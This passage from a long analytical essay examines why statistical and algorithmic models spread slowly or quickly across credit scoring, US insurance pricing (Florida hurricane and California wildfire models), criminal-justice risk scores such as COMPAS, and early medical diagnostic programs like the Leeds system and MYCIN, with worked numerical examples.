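The rise came soon after the restriction ended, which fits the idea that a requirement had been the bottleneck. But separate pricing, another obstacle, ended in the same month. The two scores had separate prices at the April launch, and Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac put them on the same grid in September. In an interview that Once quotes, a UWM executive described borrowers with a FICO score of 642 and a VantageScore of 708, a gap that could save them thousands of dollars. Borrowers with long credit histories can do worse under VantageScore, but their lenders can keep using FICO.

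A shared grid therefore rewards a lender for choosing whichever score is higher. If the two scores are equally accurate, with independent random errors of typically 20 points, the higher one overstates a borrower's true level by 20/√π, or about 11 points, on average. In practice both scores draw on the same credit files, so their errors overlap and the effect is smaller. Lenders can still have a good reason to adopt a second score that is no more accurate than the first.

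Lenders also had a financial reason to adopt VantageScore. Pulte complained that FICO had raised the price of a score by 1,800% since 2020, and a lenders' group put the increase at 700% over three years. The quick uptake is therefore weak evidence that lenders had been waiting for a better model. Some still had doubts. *Lenders skeptical as VantageScore shifts mortgage credit rules* (Once, 2026) cites a 44-year industry veteran who warned that VantageScore would take a long time to become standard.

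### Credit scoring under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes more formal duties. It classes systems that judge the creditworthiness of individuals as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check the quality of the data, document and log the system, and design it so that people can oversee it. Lenders must also assess a credit system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. Developers can generally certify these systems themselves, so they don't have to wait for an outside body to do it, as the makers of medical devices do.

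The Act, as adopted in 2024, set August 2026 as the start of these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027. The duties are too recent to explain why European lenders built simple scorecards in earlier decades, but they could influence what lenders build next. If the Act's definition of AI covers machine-learning models but not basic scorecards, lenders have one more reason to keep their scorecards.

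## Insurance pricing under different state rules

American insurers sell much the same policies across the country but price them under rules that differ from state to state. If insurers use a model in one state but not another, the technology is unlikely to be the reason. The rules may be, but states also differ in their weather, courts and politics.

An insurer's rate filing lists its rates, the facts about a customer that raise or lower them, and the data that support both. State rules determine when the insurer may start charging those rates. Some states use prior approval, some use file and use, and others use open competition, which relies on rivalry between insurers to keep prices reasonable.

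States differ less in the legal test they apply to rates than in when they apply it. Rates must not be "excessive, inadequate, or unfairly discriminatory". An excessive rate gives the insurer too much profit, and an inadequate one brings in too little to pay claims. Unfair discrimination means charging different prices to people with the same expected costs. Insurers may charge young drivers more if those drivers cost more to insure, so for most characteristics an insurer can defend itself against an accusation of unfairness by showing that its model is accurate.

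### How a pricing model works

Car and home insurers commonly estimate costs with a generalised linear model, a type of regression in which each fact about a customer multiplies the price. Suppose a car insurer expects $500 a year in claims from a country driver over 25 with ordinary mileage. Being under 25 multiplies the cost by 1.6, living in a city by 1.25 and driving very little by 0.9. A young city driver with low mileage then costs 500 × 1.6 × 1.25 × 0.9 = $900. If the insurer needs a quarter of each premium for expenses and profit, it charges 900/0.75 = $1,200. The model does the multiplication as addition, on a logarithmic scale:

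ln(cost) = ln 500 + ln 1.6 + ln 1.25 + ln 0.9

As with a credit scorecard, the insurer has to estimate all the multipliers together. Suppose half of city drivers are under 25 but only a fifth of country drivers are. Leaving mileage aside, the average city driver costs 1.25 × (0.5 × 1.6 + 0.5) = 1.625 times the base, and the average country driver costs 0.2 × 1.6 + 0.8 = 1.12 times the base, a ratio of 1.45. An insurer that set the city multiplier by comparing these averages would charge young city drivers twice for their age, because it would charge all city drivers 45% more instead of 25%.

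This kind of model suits a rate filing because an examiner can recalculate any premium with a calculator and question a single multiplier. If the regulator objects to one, the insurer can often change it without rebuilding the rest of the model. A model made of thousands of decision trees has no single multiplier to question. An insurer can still use machine learning to discover, for example, that young drivers of powerful cars cost more to insure than the two separate multipliers imply, and then file that combination as one more multiplier, so that the regulator would see only the simple model.

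### Florida's hurricane commission

Hurricanes and large wildfires are too rare to produce enough claims for a regression. A catastrophe model instead simulates thousands of possible years of storms or fires, estimates the damage to each insured building and applies the terms of the policy. If a $500,000 house burns down in 40 of 10,000 simulated years, its average annual loss is 40 × 500,000/10,000 = $2,000. If clearing the brush around the house means it burns down in only 25 of those years, the average annual loss falls to $1,250.

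Florida's legislature created the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology in 1995, three years after Hurricane Andrew, partly to settle disputes between actuaries about computer models, according to the commission's *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities* (2025). The commission could consider models that the state's insurance department had rejected. It adopted its first standards for these models in June 1996, and accepted one company's model under them and three under the 1997 edition.

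A company that wants its model accepted first submits documentation, and the commission lists the deficiencies the company has to fix. A team that includes meteorologists, engineers, statisticians and actuaries then visits the company to inspect the model. The commission discusses trade secrets in private but votes in public, member by member.

Nobody can check a catastrophe model just by waiting for outcomes. A town with a 1% chance of a destructive fire each year has a 61% chance of going 50 years without one (0.99⁵⁰), and a town with a 2% chance has a 36% chance, so 50 years without a fire is only weak evidence of which estimate is right. Florida's reviewers instead compare the model's estimates with insurers' losses in past hurricanes, change the inputs to see how the results respond, and check that losses vary with risk in a logical way.

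The commission revised its standards every year until 2009 and now does so every two years. Verisk had the first accepted model and has since had one accepted under all 21 editions up to 2023. Karen Clark & Company entered the market in 2017 and Impact Forecasting in 2019, even though they would have to prove their models repeatedly. Six organisations had models accepted under the 2023 standards, including a public model that the commission first accepted under its 2006 standards.

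The standards changed what the models contained. In May 2007, PropertyCasualty360 (2007) reported that Risk Management Solutions (RMS) had withdrawn a new version after the commission's team warned that it would fail. That version used a five-year forecast that assumed hurricanes would stay as frequent as they had been since 1995. By late June, according to PropertyCasualty360, the commission had certified a version that used the plain average since 1900. RMS complained that the commission was not adapting to newer methods. No hurricane made landfall in Florida between late 2005 and September 2016. That doesn't prove the forecast was unreasonable, but it gives little reason to think the commission had kept out a better model.

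Florida's standard clearly permitted insurers to use catastrophe models. In 2002 insurers could choose whether to use a model the state's commission had accepted, according to the text of the law on the Florida Senate website. They must now use methods the commission has accepted, without adjusting them. Most other states came to allow catastrophe models without a commission like Florida's, so the models did not need a formal standard to spread.

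### California's ban on wildfire models

California took nearly three decades longer to allow wildfire models. In 1988 the state's voters passed Proposition 103, which requires insurers to get approval before raising rates. The rules that followed, set out in the California Code of Regulations' *Catastrophe Adjustment*, required insurers to base the wildfire part of a homeowner's premium on past claims averaged over at least 20 years.

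An average of this kind changes late and then sharply. Suppose an insurer pays $5 million in wildfire claims in each of 19 years and $305 million in the twentieth. Its average jumps from $5 million to (19 × $5 million + $305 million)/20 = $20 million, although the danger to its customers' homes may have risen gradually over the 20 years. The average also doesn't account for whether a homeowner has cleared brush.

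The California Department of Insurance acknowledged in *Department of Insurance expanding coverage for Californians who need it most* (2025) that wildfire models had existed for more than 20 years and that every other state allowed insurers to use them in setting rates, so a lack of models was not the obstacle. Karen Clark & Company said regulators in 24 other states had already accepted its wildfire model, according to The Royal Gazette's *KCC US wildfire model approved for California*.

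California changed the rule in December 2024. According to the department's *In a California "first," Commissioner Lara announces enforcement of regulation* (2024), insurers could use reviewed models, but in return major companies had to write policies in wildfire-distressed areas at a rate of at least 85% of their statewide market share. The California Code of Regulations' *Use of Catastrophe Models* also requires an insurer to show that its model uses the best available science, produces the soundest estimate of losses and accounts for efforts to reduce the risk, such as forest management.

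A model adviser at the department reviewed Verisk's wildfire model in only about five months, from 20 February to 24 July 2025. The department's *Public Notice of the Issuance of a Pre-Application Required Information Determination* (2025) describes 13 sessions with the company and members of the public on how the model simulates fires, damage and insured losses. The adviser gave Verisk test data to see how the results changed with vegetation, building features and policy terms. By 1 August the department had also reviewed models from Moody's and Karen Clark & Company. The companies had years of evidence from other states, which helped the reviews go quickly.

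| | Hurricane models in Florida | Wildfire models in California |
|---|---|---|
| Rule that opened the way | 1995 | December 2024 |
| First acceptance | Under the 1996 standards | July 2025 |
| Reviewer | Expert commission with its own inspection team | Model adviser in the insurance department, with public participants |
| Renewal | For each new edition of the standards | After four years, or after a substantial change |
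| Effect on insurers | Must use accepted methods, without adjusting them | May use a reviewed model if they meet commitments on coverage |

Mercury Insurance submitted the first filing to use a reviewed wildfire model on 15 August 2025, three weeks after the first determination (Mercury Insurance, 2025). The department had approved that filing and one from CSAA by 20 December, according to *Mercury Insurance and CSAA Expand Homeowners Coverage* (2025). Mercury committed to more than 6,000 new policies over two years.

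In comments on a draft of the rule, Consumer Watchdog (2024), an advocacy group that often opposes rate increases, objected that the review was voluntary and discouraged independent experts from examining the models. It asked for a public model instead. When Mercury filed, a critic quoted in E&E News' *As insurers leave California, one vows to cover additional risky homes* called Mercury's model a "black-box" that outsiders could not check. The department publishes the required information about a model once an insurer files rates based on it, but keeps the rest of what it reviewed confidential.

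### Other causes of the delay and the retreat

The narrower rule on past wildfire claims explains the absence of wildfire models better than Proposition 103 alone. The proposition makes every rate increase slow and open to challenge, but California let insurers use catastrophe models to price earthquake cover under the same proposition and the same regulator. The rule on past claims was a ban rather than an assurance requirement, because no evidence about a wildfire model would have satisfied it. Insurers waited decades for permission to use wildfire models, although proving one took five months.

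It is less clear how much the ban mattered in its early years, because insurers had less reason to want wildfire models while their losses from fires were low. The actuarial consultancy Milliman estimated that the fires of 2017 and 2018 cost California's home insurers about twice the total underwriting profit they had made in the previous 26 years. After that, pricing from past averages became a serious problem for them.

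The ban applied to prices and left insurers largely free to choose their customers. A company could use a wildfire model to identify houses that were too risky and refuse to insure them, but it could not use the model to charge their owners more. Many insurers withdrew from dangerous areas, leaving homeowners with the FAIR Plan, the state's insurer of last resort. State Farm stopped selling new home policies altogether. Law360's *State Farm Plans Calif. Return For Fire-Hardened Homes* reports that more than three years later State Farm filed plans to resume sales, for homes whose owners had made them more resistant to fire. The ban may thus have led insurers to use the models in a way that harmed homeowners more than higher prices would have.

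It is much harder to say whether allowing the models brought insurance back. According to KQED, California had also been the only state that barred insurers from passing on the cost of reinsurance, the insurance they buy for themselves. The same reforms lifted that ban. Any recovery could come from either change, or from the higher rates that followed.

The recovery has been modest so far. Sumagaysay (2026), in *Insurers say they're starting to write new California homeowner policies*, reports Consumer Watchdog's count of 12,189 promised policies since January 2025, against $571 million in rate increases that insurers had requested or secured. Only five of the ten companies that asked for increases had promised to sell more policies, though some of the others said they already met the 85% threshold. The department calls the count "incomplete and premature", and insurers may sell more or fewer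 policies than they promised. Still, ten companies filed under the new rules in little more than a year, so the pricing models have spread quickly, and much faster than the coverage they were supposed to bring.

Florida's history supports the same conclusion. Its insurers have had accepted hurricane models since the 1990s, yet in 2022 the legislature had to set up a unit to monitor the stability of property insurers. Accurate pricing does not ensure that homeowners can afford coverage or that insurers can bear the losses.

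California's arrangement could still change. *Incoming California Commissioner Kim to Review Lara's Insurance Reforms* (Jergler, 2026) reports that the next commissioner, Jane Kim, has proposed a compulsory public programme to cover wildfire risk. Private insurers would still sell the rest of a homeowner's cover, so they would have little use for wildfire models in setting their rates. The programme would base its own premiums partly on each home's risk. It would need the support of the legislature and the governor.

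### Credit-based insurance scores

Credit-based insurance scores use some of the same records as lenders' credit scores but predict insurance claims instead of missed payments. Insurers adopted them quickly from the 1990s, and by 2007 all the major car insurers used them in some way, according to a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) report to Congress that year. California, Hawaii and Massachusetts did not allow them in car insurance, so national companies that relied on the scores elsewhere had to set prices without them in those states.

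The FTC found that the scores predicted the cost of claims. It also found that black and Hispanic customers were more likely to have low scores, and that using scores raised average predicted risk by 10% for black customers and 4.2% for Hispanic customers. The scores still predicted claims within each racial group, so they were not simply a substitute for race. The FTC tried but failed to build a score that predicted claims just as well with smaller differences between groups. One commissioner dissented, partly because the insurers had supplied the data voluntarily.

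Better evidence that credit-based insurance scores are accurate would not have ended the state bans, because many opponents object to the scores even if they predict claims. These opponents think it is unfair to charge a careful driver more because she lost her job and fell behind on her bills. Both sides found support in the FTC's report, and the bans stayed in place.

### State rules on AI

Colorado has gone furthest in making insurers look for this kind of difference. A 2021 law forbids them to use outside consumer data, or algorithms that rely on it, in ways that unfairly discriminate by race or other protected characteristics. The law also provides for testing. The first rules took effect in 2023 and covered how life insurers govern and document their models. A draft testing rule from the same year would have required life insurers to estimate applicants' race from their names and addresses,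 then compare acceptance rates and premiums across groups.

Most states require less. In December 2023 the NAIC adopted a model bulletin that each state can issue to its own insurers. Under the bulletin, insurers are expected to have a written programme for managing AI, including systems from vendors, and examiners may ask to see the records. The bulletin does not require insurers to get approval before using AI.

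In March 2026 regulators began piloting a common set of questions for those examinations, the AI Systems Evaluation Tool. Foley & Lardner's *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* (2026) lists 12 participating states, including California, Colorado and Florida. The questions include ones about the data behind an insurer's models. The NAIC (2026) planned to revise the tool in the autumn and consider adopting it in November. At a meeting recorded by the NAIC, a commissioner told industry representatives that the NAIC has no authority to make states join the pilot. The representatives opposed a model law on AI and preferred further guidance.

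These examinations mostly concern systems already in use, so they can make an insurer more cautious but cannot delay a launch. Florida's hurricane commission is an exception. In October 2025 it added a standard on AI to its review, so modelling companies must now document where they use AI, how they trained it and how they measured its effectiveness before the commission will accept their models. At the time, five of the commission's 12 seats were vacant, including those for experts in statistics, meteorology and computer systems.

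The examples of catastrophe models and credit scores show that a ban in one state can keep out a tool that insurers use elsewhere. They do not show whether prior approval, which allows a model only after a review, reduces the use of machine learning compared with file and use. The best evidence would come from comparing the same company's filings for the same product in several states. Even that comparison could miss an effect, because a company might build one national model to satisfy its strictest regulator and file it everywhere.

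## Risk scores in parole, bail and sentencing

American officials can generally use actuarial tools on prisoners and defendants without a regulator's approval. If proof requirements were the main obstacle to adoption, the criminal justice system should have adopted these tools early.

In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 men paroled from three Illinois prisons. He collected 21 facts about each man, including his age, crime, sentence and earlier offences, and compared them with whether he later broke parole.

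### Burgess's points

Suppose a parole board has records of 1,000 past parolees, and 280 of them (28%) broke parole.

| Fact | Better category | Broke parole | Worse category | Broke parole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier record | None (400 men) | 16% | Some (600 men) | 36% |
| Work before prison | Steady (300 men) | 14% | Irregular (700 men) | 34% |
| Conduct in prison | Never punished (500 men) | 20% | Punished (500 men) | 36% |

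Burgess gave a man one point for each category he belonged to that had a below-average violation rate. A man with earlier convictions, steady work and no punishments in prison would score two. The board would then look up how often past parolees with the same score broke parole. In an invented sample, the rates were 47% for men with no points, 31% for one point, 14% for two and 4% for three, so the board would put his risk at 14%.

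Critics objected almost immediately that every point counts the same. In the table, conduct in prison separates good risks from bad ones less sharply than the other two facts do, but it earns the same point. Equal weights do have an advantage over weights estimated from a small sample, which partly reflect chance. A board that used the estimated weights would apply those chance patterns to new prisoners.

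Among Burgess's 1,000 cases from Joliet prison, 1.5% of the men who scored at least 16 points broke parole, compared with 76% of those who scored fewer than five. Burgess built the score from the same men, so it would probably have been less accurate on new ones.

### Formulas against experts

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinical prediction, in which an expert weighs the facts in his head, with statistical prediction, in which a fixed rule combines them. He found about 20 studies that compared the two, and in nearly all of them the rule did at least as well as the expert.

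Later reviews reached the same conclusion with far more evidence. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies of health and human behaviour and found that rules were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Depending on the analysis, the rules did substantially better in 33–47% of the studies and the experts in 6–16%. In 2006 Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues estimated the rules' advantage at about 13%. Rules and experts were similarly accurate in many of the studies, so a parole board that ignored Meehl may not have lost much accuracy.

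### Forty years of little use

Illinois employed actuaries in its prisons from 1933. Other states hardly used actuarial risk tools until the 1970s, though no approving body had stopped them. California and the federal government adopted the tools in that decade, and 26 more states had done so by 2004.

Some early tools were crude. A 1931 model sorted prisoners into "social types" that included the hobo, the ne'er-do-well and the gangster. Parole boards also had wide discretion and rarely had to explain their decisions, so they had no need for a table of risks.

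That changed for the federal parole board in the early 1970s, when critics and courts attacked its unexplained decisions. In 1972 it began testing guidelines that set a usual range of prison time based on the seriousness of the crime and a "salient factor score", which added up points for nine facts about the prisoner. Congress wrote parole guidelines into law in 1976. Lenders were turning to scorecards in the same years for a similar reason.

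Sentencing reform then ended the use of risk scores in parole decisions where parole was abolished, but created a use for them in sentencing. Congress abolished parole for federal crimes committed from November 1987. Virginia abolished it in 1994 and lengthened sentences for violent offenders. To free prison beds for them, the state set a goal of keeping 25% of nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison, and proposed using a risk score to select which ones. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) reports that by 2019, 28 states used risk scores at sentencing and at least seven more did so in some counties.

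Risk scores came to bail last. According to the ABA Journal, a New York study produced a points scale for bail in 1961, and Kentucky used it for decades. The Intercept (2020) reports that in 2011 Kentucky became one of the first states to require judges to consider a risk assessment before trial, as part of a law meant to reduce imprisonment and its cost. Many places later adopted risk scores because they had come to see cash bail as unjust.

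Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Pretrial Assessment Research Summary* (2023) counts 14 states that passed laws on pretrial tools in 2017. It also cites a 2019 survey in which close to two thirds of jurisdictions used such a tool, many for less than five years. Neither figure measures how many bail decisions depend on a tool.

Risk scores first spread in parole because of demands for accountability, and their later spread was mostly due to crowding and bail reform. Better evidence of accuracy seems to have mattered little, because the case for formulas had already been strong since the 1950s.

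### Validation after the fact

Some laws require evidence that a risk assessment tool works. Ohio's requires a "single validated risk assessment tool", but it lets the prison department, which also uses the tool, choose which one.

Kentucky adopted a revised bail tool in 2006. In June 2011, as the new law was coming into force, the state's courts announced that an outside institute had found the tool among the best in the country, according to *Federal study validates risk-assessment tool used by Kentucky courts for pretrial release* (2011). Work on its replacement then showed that, although the tool as a whole had been validated, its questions about employment history and personal references did not predict how released defendants behaved.

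*State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin Supreme Court decision, summarises earlier studies of COMPAS, which had mixed results. In 2007 reviewers for California's prison department found "no sound evidence" that COMPAS predicted reoffending by the state's inmates, and could not recommend it. Three years later a second California study concluded that it was reliable. The accuracy of its general score had reached the conventional standard of 0.70, but that of its violence score had not. New York validated its own version of COMPAS in 2012.

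An expert witness for Loomis testified that the sentencing judge did not even know whether COMPAS had compared the defendant with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. The court's answer was to require a written warning in any presentence report that includes a COMPAS score. The warning must mention the secret formula and the lack of a Wisconsin study. It must also tell the judge that:

- some studies suggest that it rates too many minority offenders as high-risk
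- the scores identify high-risk groups, and cannot pick out a high-risk individual
- the developer designed the tool for corrections staff, who use it to plan treatment and supervision.

Disclosing that evidence is missing is much easier than producing it, so the ruling gave Wisconsin little reason to stop using COMPAS or to hurry a study.

Loomis also argued that COMPAS would fail the test for scientific evidence at trial. The court declined to consider this because the rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing. The federal rules of evidence do not apply to bail or sentencing either, so the proposed Rule 707 on machine-generated evidence would not cover the decisions in which risk scores matter most.

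### Two meanings of a fair score

Two months before the Loomis ruling, the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation of COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida. It compared people's scores with their arrests in the two years after they were scored.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share rearrested | 51% | 39% |
| Of those not rearrested, share scored medium or high | 45% | 23% |
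| Of those rearrested, share scored low | 28% | 48% |
| Of those scored medium or high, share rearrested | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the two middle rows. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have had a medium or high score. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied with figures like those in the last row, which show that such a score meant roughly the same risk of reoffending for both groups.

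Both sides' calculations were correct. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 people in one group will be rearrested, and 400 of 1,000 in another. In each group, a tool flags 60% of the people who will be rearrested, and 60% of the people it flags are rearrested. In the first group, it flags 500 people, 300 of them correctly, so it wrongly flags 200 of the 500 who will not be rearrested, or 40%. In the second, it flags 400 people, 240 of them correctly, so it wrongly flags 160 of the 600 who will not be rearrested, or 27%. If rearrest rates differ between groups, an imperfect tool that is equal across them on the first two measures cannot also have equal rates of wrongly flagging people who will not be rearrested.

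More validation would therefore not have settled the dispute. Somebody with authority had to decide which kind of error mattered most, and the Wisconsin court left that decision to each judge. Arrests also depend on policing, so the top row may overstate the difference in offending.

### What judges did with the scores

Kentucky's 2011 law made release without cash bail the default for low- and moderate-risk defendants, though judges could override it. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), the economist Megan Stevenson found that judges at first set cash bail much less often, but over time returned to their earlier practices. The share of defendants released rose only slightly. Missed court dates and crime by released defendants also rose a little.

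Kentucky switched to the Public Safety Assessment in July 2013. A year later, the Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Results from the First Six Months of the Public Safety Assessment* (2014) reported that the new tool had cut crime among released defendants by close to 15% while more defendants were released. Stevenson reports that the foundation later withdrew the claim. Even if the figure were correct, it would compare a new score with an old one, so it could not show that scores improve on judges.

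Virginia provides better evidence. The state launched its tool for nonviolent offenders in 2002, eight years after setting the goal the tool was meant to serve. A probation officer or prosecutor fills in a worksheet, and an offender who scores below a cut-off gets a recommendation for an alternative to jail or prison. People just below the cut-off are much like those just above it, so Stevenson and Doleac compared the two groups. The recommendation made an offender six percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison and shortened sentences by about 23%.

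Judges noticed the scores, but fewer than half of the offenders recommended for an alternative received one. Judges did not have to give a reason for ignoring a recommendation, because a sentence in the ordinary range still counted as compliance. Stevenson and Doleac also compared eligible and ineligible offenders before and after the tool's launch. They found no net effect on the number of nonviolent offenders sent to jail or prison, and no robust evidence that the tool reduced reoffending. Judges also seemed to use it less over time.

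Much of the gap came from the treatment of young offenders. Youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending, but judges have traditionally treated it as a reason for mercy. If they had followed the tool completely, young defendants' chance of going to jail or prison would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants, but it rose by only four.

Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders could only raise the top of the recommended range, yet sentences for rape fell after the state introduced it. Stevenson and Doleac speculate that low scores gave judges political cover for leniency. A judge can expect more blame for being lenient with someone who then reoffends than for locking up someone harmless, and a low score might let the judge deflect some of that blame.

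The Virginia study covers only one state in the early 2000s, but judges elsewhere have ignored advice at least as often. *Judging Risk* cites a federal judge's finding that judges in Harris County, Texas, departed from county pretrial staff's release recommendations as much as 66% of the time.

### Bail reform without the scores

California nearly made risk tools compulsory. A 2018 law would have abolished cash bail and used the tools to help judges decide whom to release. The bail industry forced a referendum, and in November 2020 56% of voters rejected the law, according to EPIC's *California Voters Reject Proposition to Mandate Pretrial Risk Assessment Use* (2020).

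The opponents included bail companies, which had an obvious interest in keeping cash bail, and, according to HuffPost, Human Rights Watch. Critics feared that the tools and the extra discretion for judges would worsen racial inequality. The ballot summary put the cost of the new process in the mid hundreds of millions of dollars a year and the jail savings in the tens of millions. The vote doesn't show how many Californians objected to the tools themselves, because a single question covered cash bail, cost and algorithms. Counties that already had a tool could keep it.

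Other places have since reformed bail without relying on a score. Illinois abolished cash bail in 2023, and its law lets judges consult a risk tool but bars them from detaining anyone on the result alone. Under a 2019 settlement, Harris County releases most people charged with misdemeanours without requiring upfront payment. A ruling in October 2026 left that policy in place (Nguyen, 2026, *Harris County’s cashless bail policy for misdemeanors upheld*).

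National politics has moved against bail reform. In August 2025 President Trump ordered officials to identify places that had largely ended cash bail, so that the government could withhold federal money from them. *Some court-watchers say LA judges are setting higher bail for Latinos* (Hernández, 2026) reports that judges in Los Angeles were still setting cash bail in July 2026. *9 years after bail reform, pretrial detention rates remain the same* (Whiting, 2026) describes research that found no change in detention in Connecticut since the state's reform. Risk scores remain in wide use, but reformers no longer treat them as the natural replacement for cash bail.

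### Loose rules and simple tools

Parole boards were slow to adopt risk scores even though proof requirements were weak. They could have copied Burgess's method at little cost from 1928, but most waited more than forty years. In 2017, 14 states legislated on pretrial tools. Demands for proof were, if anything, slightly stronger by then, because some laws had begun to require validation, but legislatures wanted fewer people in jail and needed a way to decide whom to detain.

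Loose rules probably saved time once a state wanted a tool. Waiting for a new local study of two-year reoffending would have delayed COMPAS in Wisconsin by more than two years, unless the state could have scored old case files instead. Even so, that delay would have been a small part of the wait since 1928.

Given the same history, proof requirements probably do not explain why the tools are so simple. Almost all of them are still weighted checklists, as Stevenson and Doleac note, yet states had few rules that would have kept out anything more complex. More complex models were possible, since Philadelphia's probation department has used random forests since about 2009 to decide how closely to supervise people. The federal prison system also uses a tool that adds up points, but under a much stricter rule. A 2018 law requires the Justice Department to validate the tool every year and check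 it for unwarranted disparities.

The small gains from machine learning explain the pattern better. In one study that Stevenson and Doleac cite, age and earlier missed court dates predicted new missed dates almost as well as machine learning with 64 factors. Their own model for Virginia explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending. A checklist is also practical where probation officers fill in forms by hand.

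The best argument for complex models is a simulation by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, in which an algorithm that decided who stayed in jail before trial cut crime by up to 24% without jailing more people. But the simulation compared the algorithm with judges rather than with a checklist, which might have achieved much of the same gain. It also assumed that judges would not override the algorithm. In Virginia, a model that made better use of age would have recommended more of the sentences that judges were already refusing to impose.

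## Early diagnostic programs that were accurate and hardly used

In 1971 a program written at the University of Leeds diagnosed acute abdominal pain more accurately than the surgeons treating the patients. Later in the decade MYCIN, a program from Stanford University, chose antibiotics about as well as specialists in infectious disease. Both programs were hardly used even though no regulator blocked them, which suggests that the need for approval is not the main thing keeping good software out of hospitals.

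### How the Leeds program reasoned

F. T. de Dombal and his colleagues chose acute abdominal pain for their diagnostic program because it is common, has few likely causes and often leads to an operation that soon shows which diagnosis was right. A doctor filled in a form about the patient's symptoms, and the program compared the answers with the records of earlier patients.

The program used Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. Of the 304 patients in the first trial, 85 had appendicitis and 149 had "non-specific" pain, which mostly meant that doctors found no cause. So before anyone examined a patient, the odds of appendicitis rather than non-specific pain were about 4 to 7. The example below uses invented frequencies for three findings in a new patient.

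| Finding | Share of appendicitis patients | Share of non-specific patients | Multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain has moved to the lower right | 48% | 12% | 4 |
| Lower right is tender | 75% | 30% | 2.5 |
| Normal appetite | 20% | 50% | 0.4 |

The new odds are 4/7 × 4 × 2.5 × 0.4 = 16/7, so appendicitis is about 70% likely. The real program used this method to report a probability for each of seven conditions.

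Like the simple credit scorecard, this calculation assumes that the findings are unrelated among patients with the same condition. It also depends on the starting odds, which differ between hospitals. In a later British trial, doctors saw about five patients with non-specific pain for each one with appendicitis. With starting odds of 1 to 5, the same three findings give appendicitis odds of 4 to 5, a probability of 44%, so the program would favour non-specific pain.

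### Good results in Leeds, poor ones in Scotland

The first trial ran for 11 months in 1971. The program used the findings that a registrar (a mid-ranking hospital doctor) recorded on first seeing each patient, and the researchers kept its answers from the surgical team. Its top choice matched the final diagnosis in 91.8% of cases, against 79.6% for the most senior doctor who saw the patient. The senior doctor had an advantage in this comparison, often seeing the patient hours later, when the signs were clearer. The surgeons performed more than twenty unnecessary operations for suspected appendicitis, whereas following the program would have led to six.

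A longer Leeds trial, with 552 patients, ended in August 1972. During the trial the doctors themselves improved, and the share of inflamed appendices that burst before surgery fell from 36% to 4%. After the trial the share gradually rose back towards its old level. Some of the benefit evidently came from the routine around the computer and lasted only while that routine continued.

Adams, Chan and colleagues (1986), in *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*, tested the program in eight British hospitals with 16,737 patients. The first doctor to see a patient made the right diagnosis in 45.6% of cases during the baseline period and 65.3% during the test period, after the computers arrived. The share of burst appendices fell from 23.7% to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.20% to 0.92% of patients, which could easily be chance.

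Four of the hospitals divided their doctors into groups to find out what was causing the improvement. A structured paper form alone raised accuracy from 45.7% to 56.7%, and the form and the computer together raised it to 64.8%, so the form alone produced more than half of the combined gain. Where doctors also received feedback on their own performance, every hospital averaged at least 68%.

The program's own accuracy was only 68.2%. Adams and colleagues note that the original study used registrars' findings, while theirs relied on more junior doctors. Later results from Scotland were worse. Sutton (1989) concluded in *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?* that programs of this kind had "no useful role" in diagnosing acute abdominal pain. An amended version was 56–62% accurate, slightly better than the original but still less accurate than the doctors.

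| Where | Patients in the study | Program's accuracy | Doctors' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds, 1971 | 304 | 91.8% | 79.6% (most senior doctor) |
| Eight British hospitals | 16,737 | 68.2% | 45.6% before, 65.3% after (first doctor) |
| Three Scottish hospitals | 6,962 | 48–59% | 65% |

The British and Scottish results can both be right. A program that is right two times in three can help a junior doctor who is right less than half the time, but it is little help to doctors who are already right 65% of the time. A hospital that bought the program because of the Leeds figures could have found it less accurate than its own doctors.

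### MYCIN's rules

MYCIN contained about 450 rules based on the judgement of experienced doctors. In a typical rule, bacterial meningitis and a recent head injury might together count as some evidence for a particular bacterium. The program worked backwards from its goal of identifying the organisms to treat, and prompted the doctor only for facts that some rule needed.

Each rule carried a certainty factor, a number for the strength of its evidence. On the scale set out in *Certainty Factor Meaning*, −1 means definitely false, +1 means definitely true and 0 means no information or evidence that cancels out. If one rule supports a bacterium with 0.6 and another with 0.5, the second closes half of the remaining gap to certainty:

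0.6 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8

If a third rule counts against the bacterium with a strength of 0.3, the result is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5.

When two of MYCIN's rules rested on the same fact, the program counted that fact twice, so its combined certainty score was too high. MYCIN's builders admit in *Major Lessons from This Work* that nothing in the system prevented this, so the people who wrote the rules had to watch for it. Edward Shortliffe, who led MYCIN's early development, later reviewed the scoring method's flaws, and in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks* he and Heckerman prefer networks grounded in probability theory.

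MYCIN performed well despite its flaws. In two early evaluations, experts approved of about 75% of its advice. The team found this disappointing, but the experts knew they were judging a computer, which may have made them stricter, according to *The Problem of Evaluation*.

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared ten prescriptions for each of ten difficult meningitis cases. The prescriptions came from the MYCIN program, five Stanford specialists, three less senior people and the doctors who had actually treated the patient. Eight specialists from other institutions judged them without knowing who had written them. They found 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, against an average of 55.5% for the Stanford specialists, the best of whom scored 62.5%. A medical student scored 30%.

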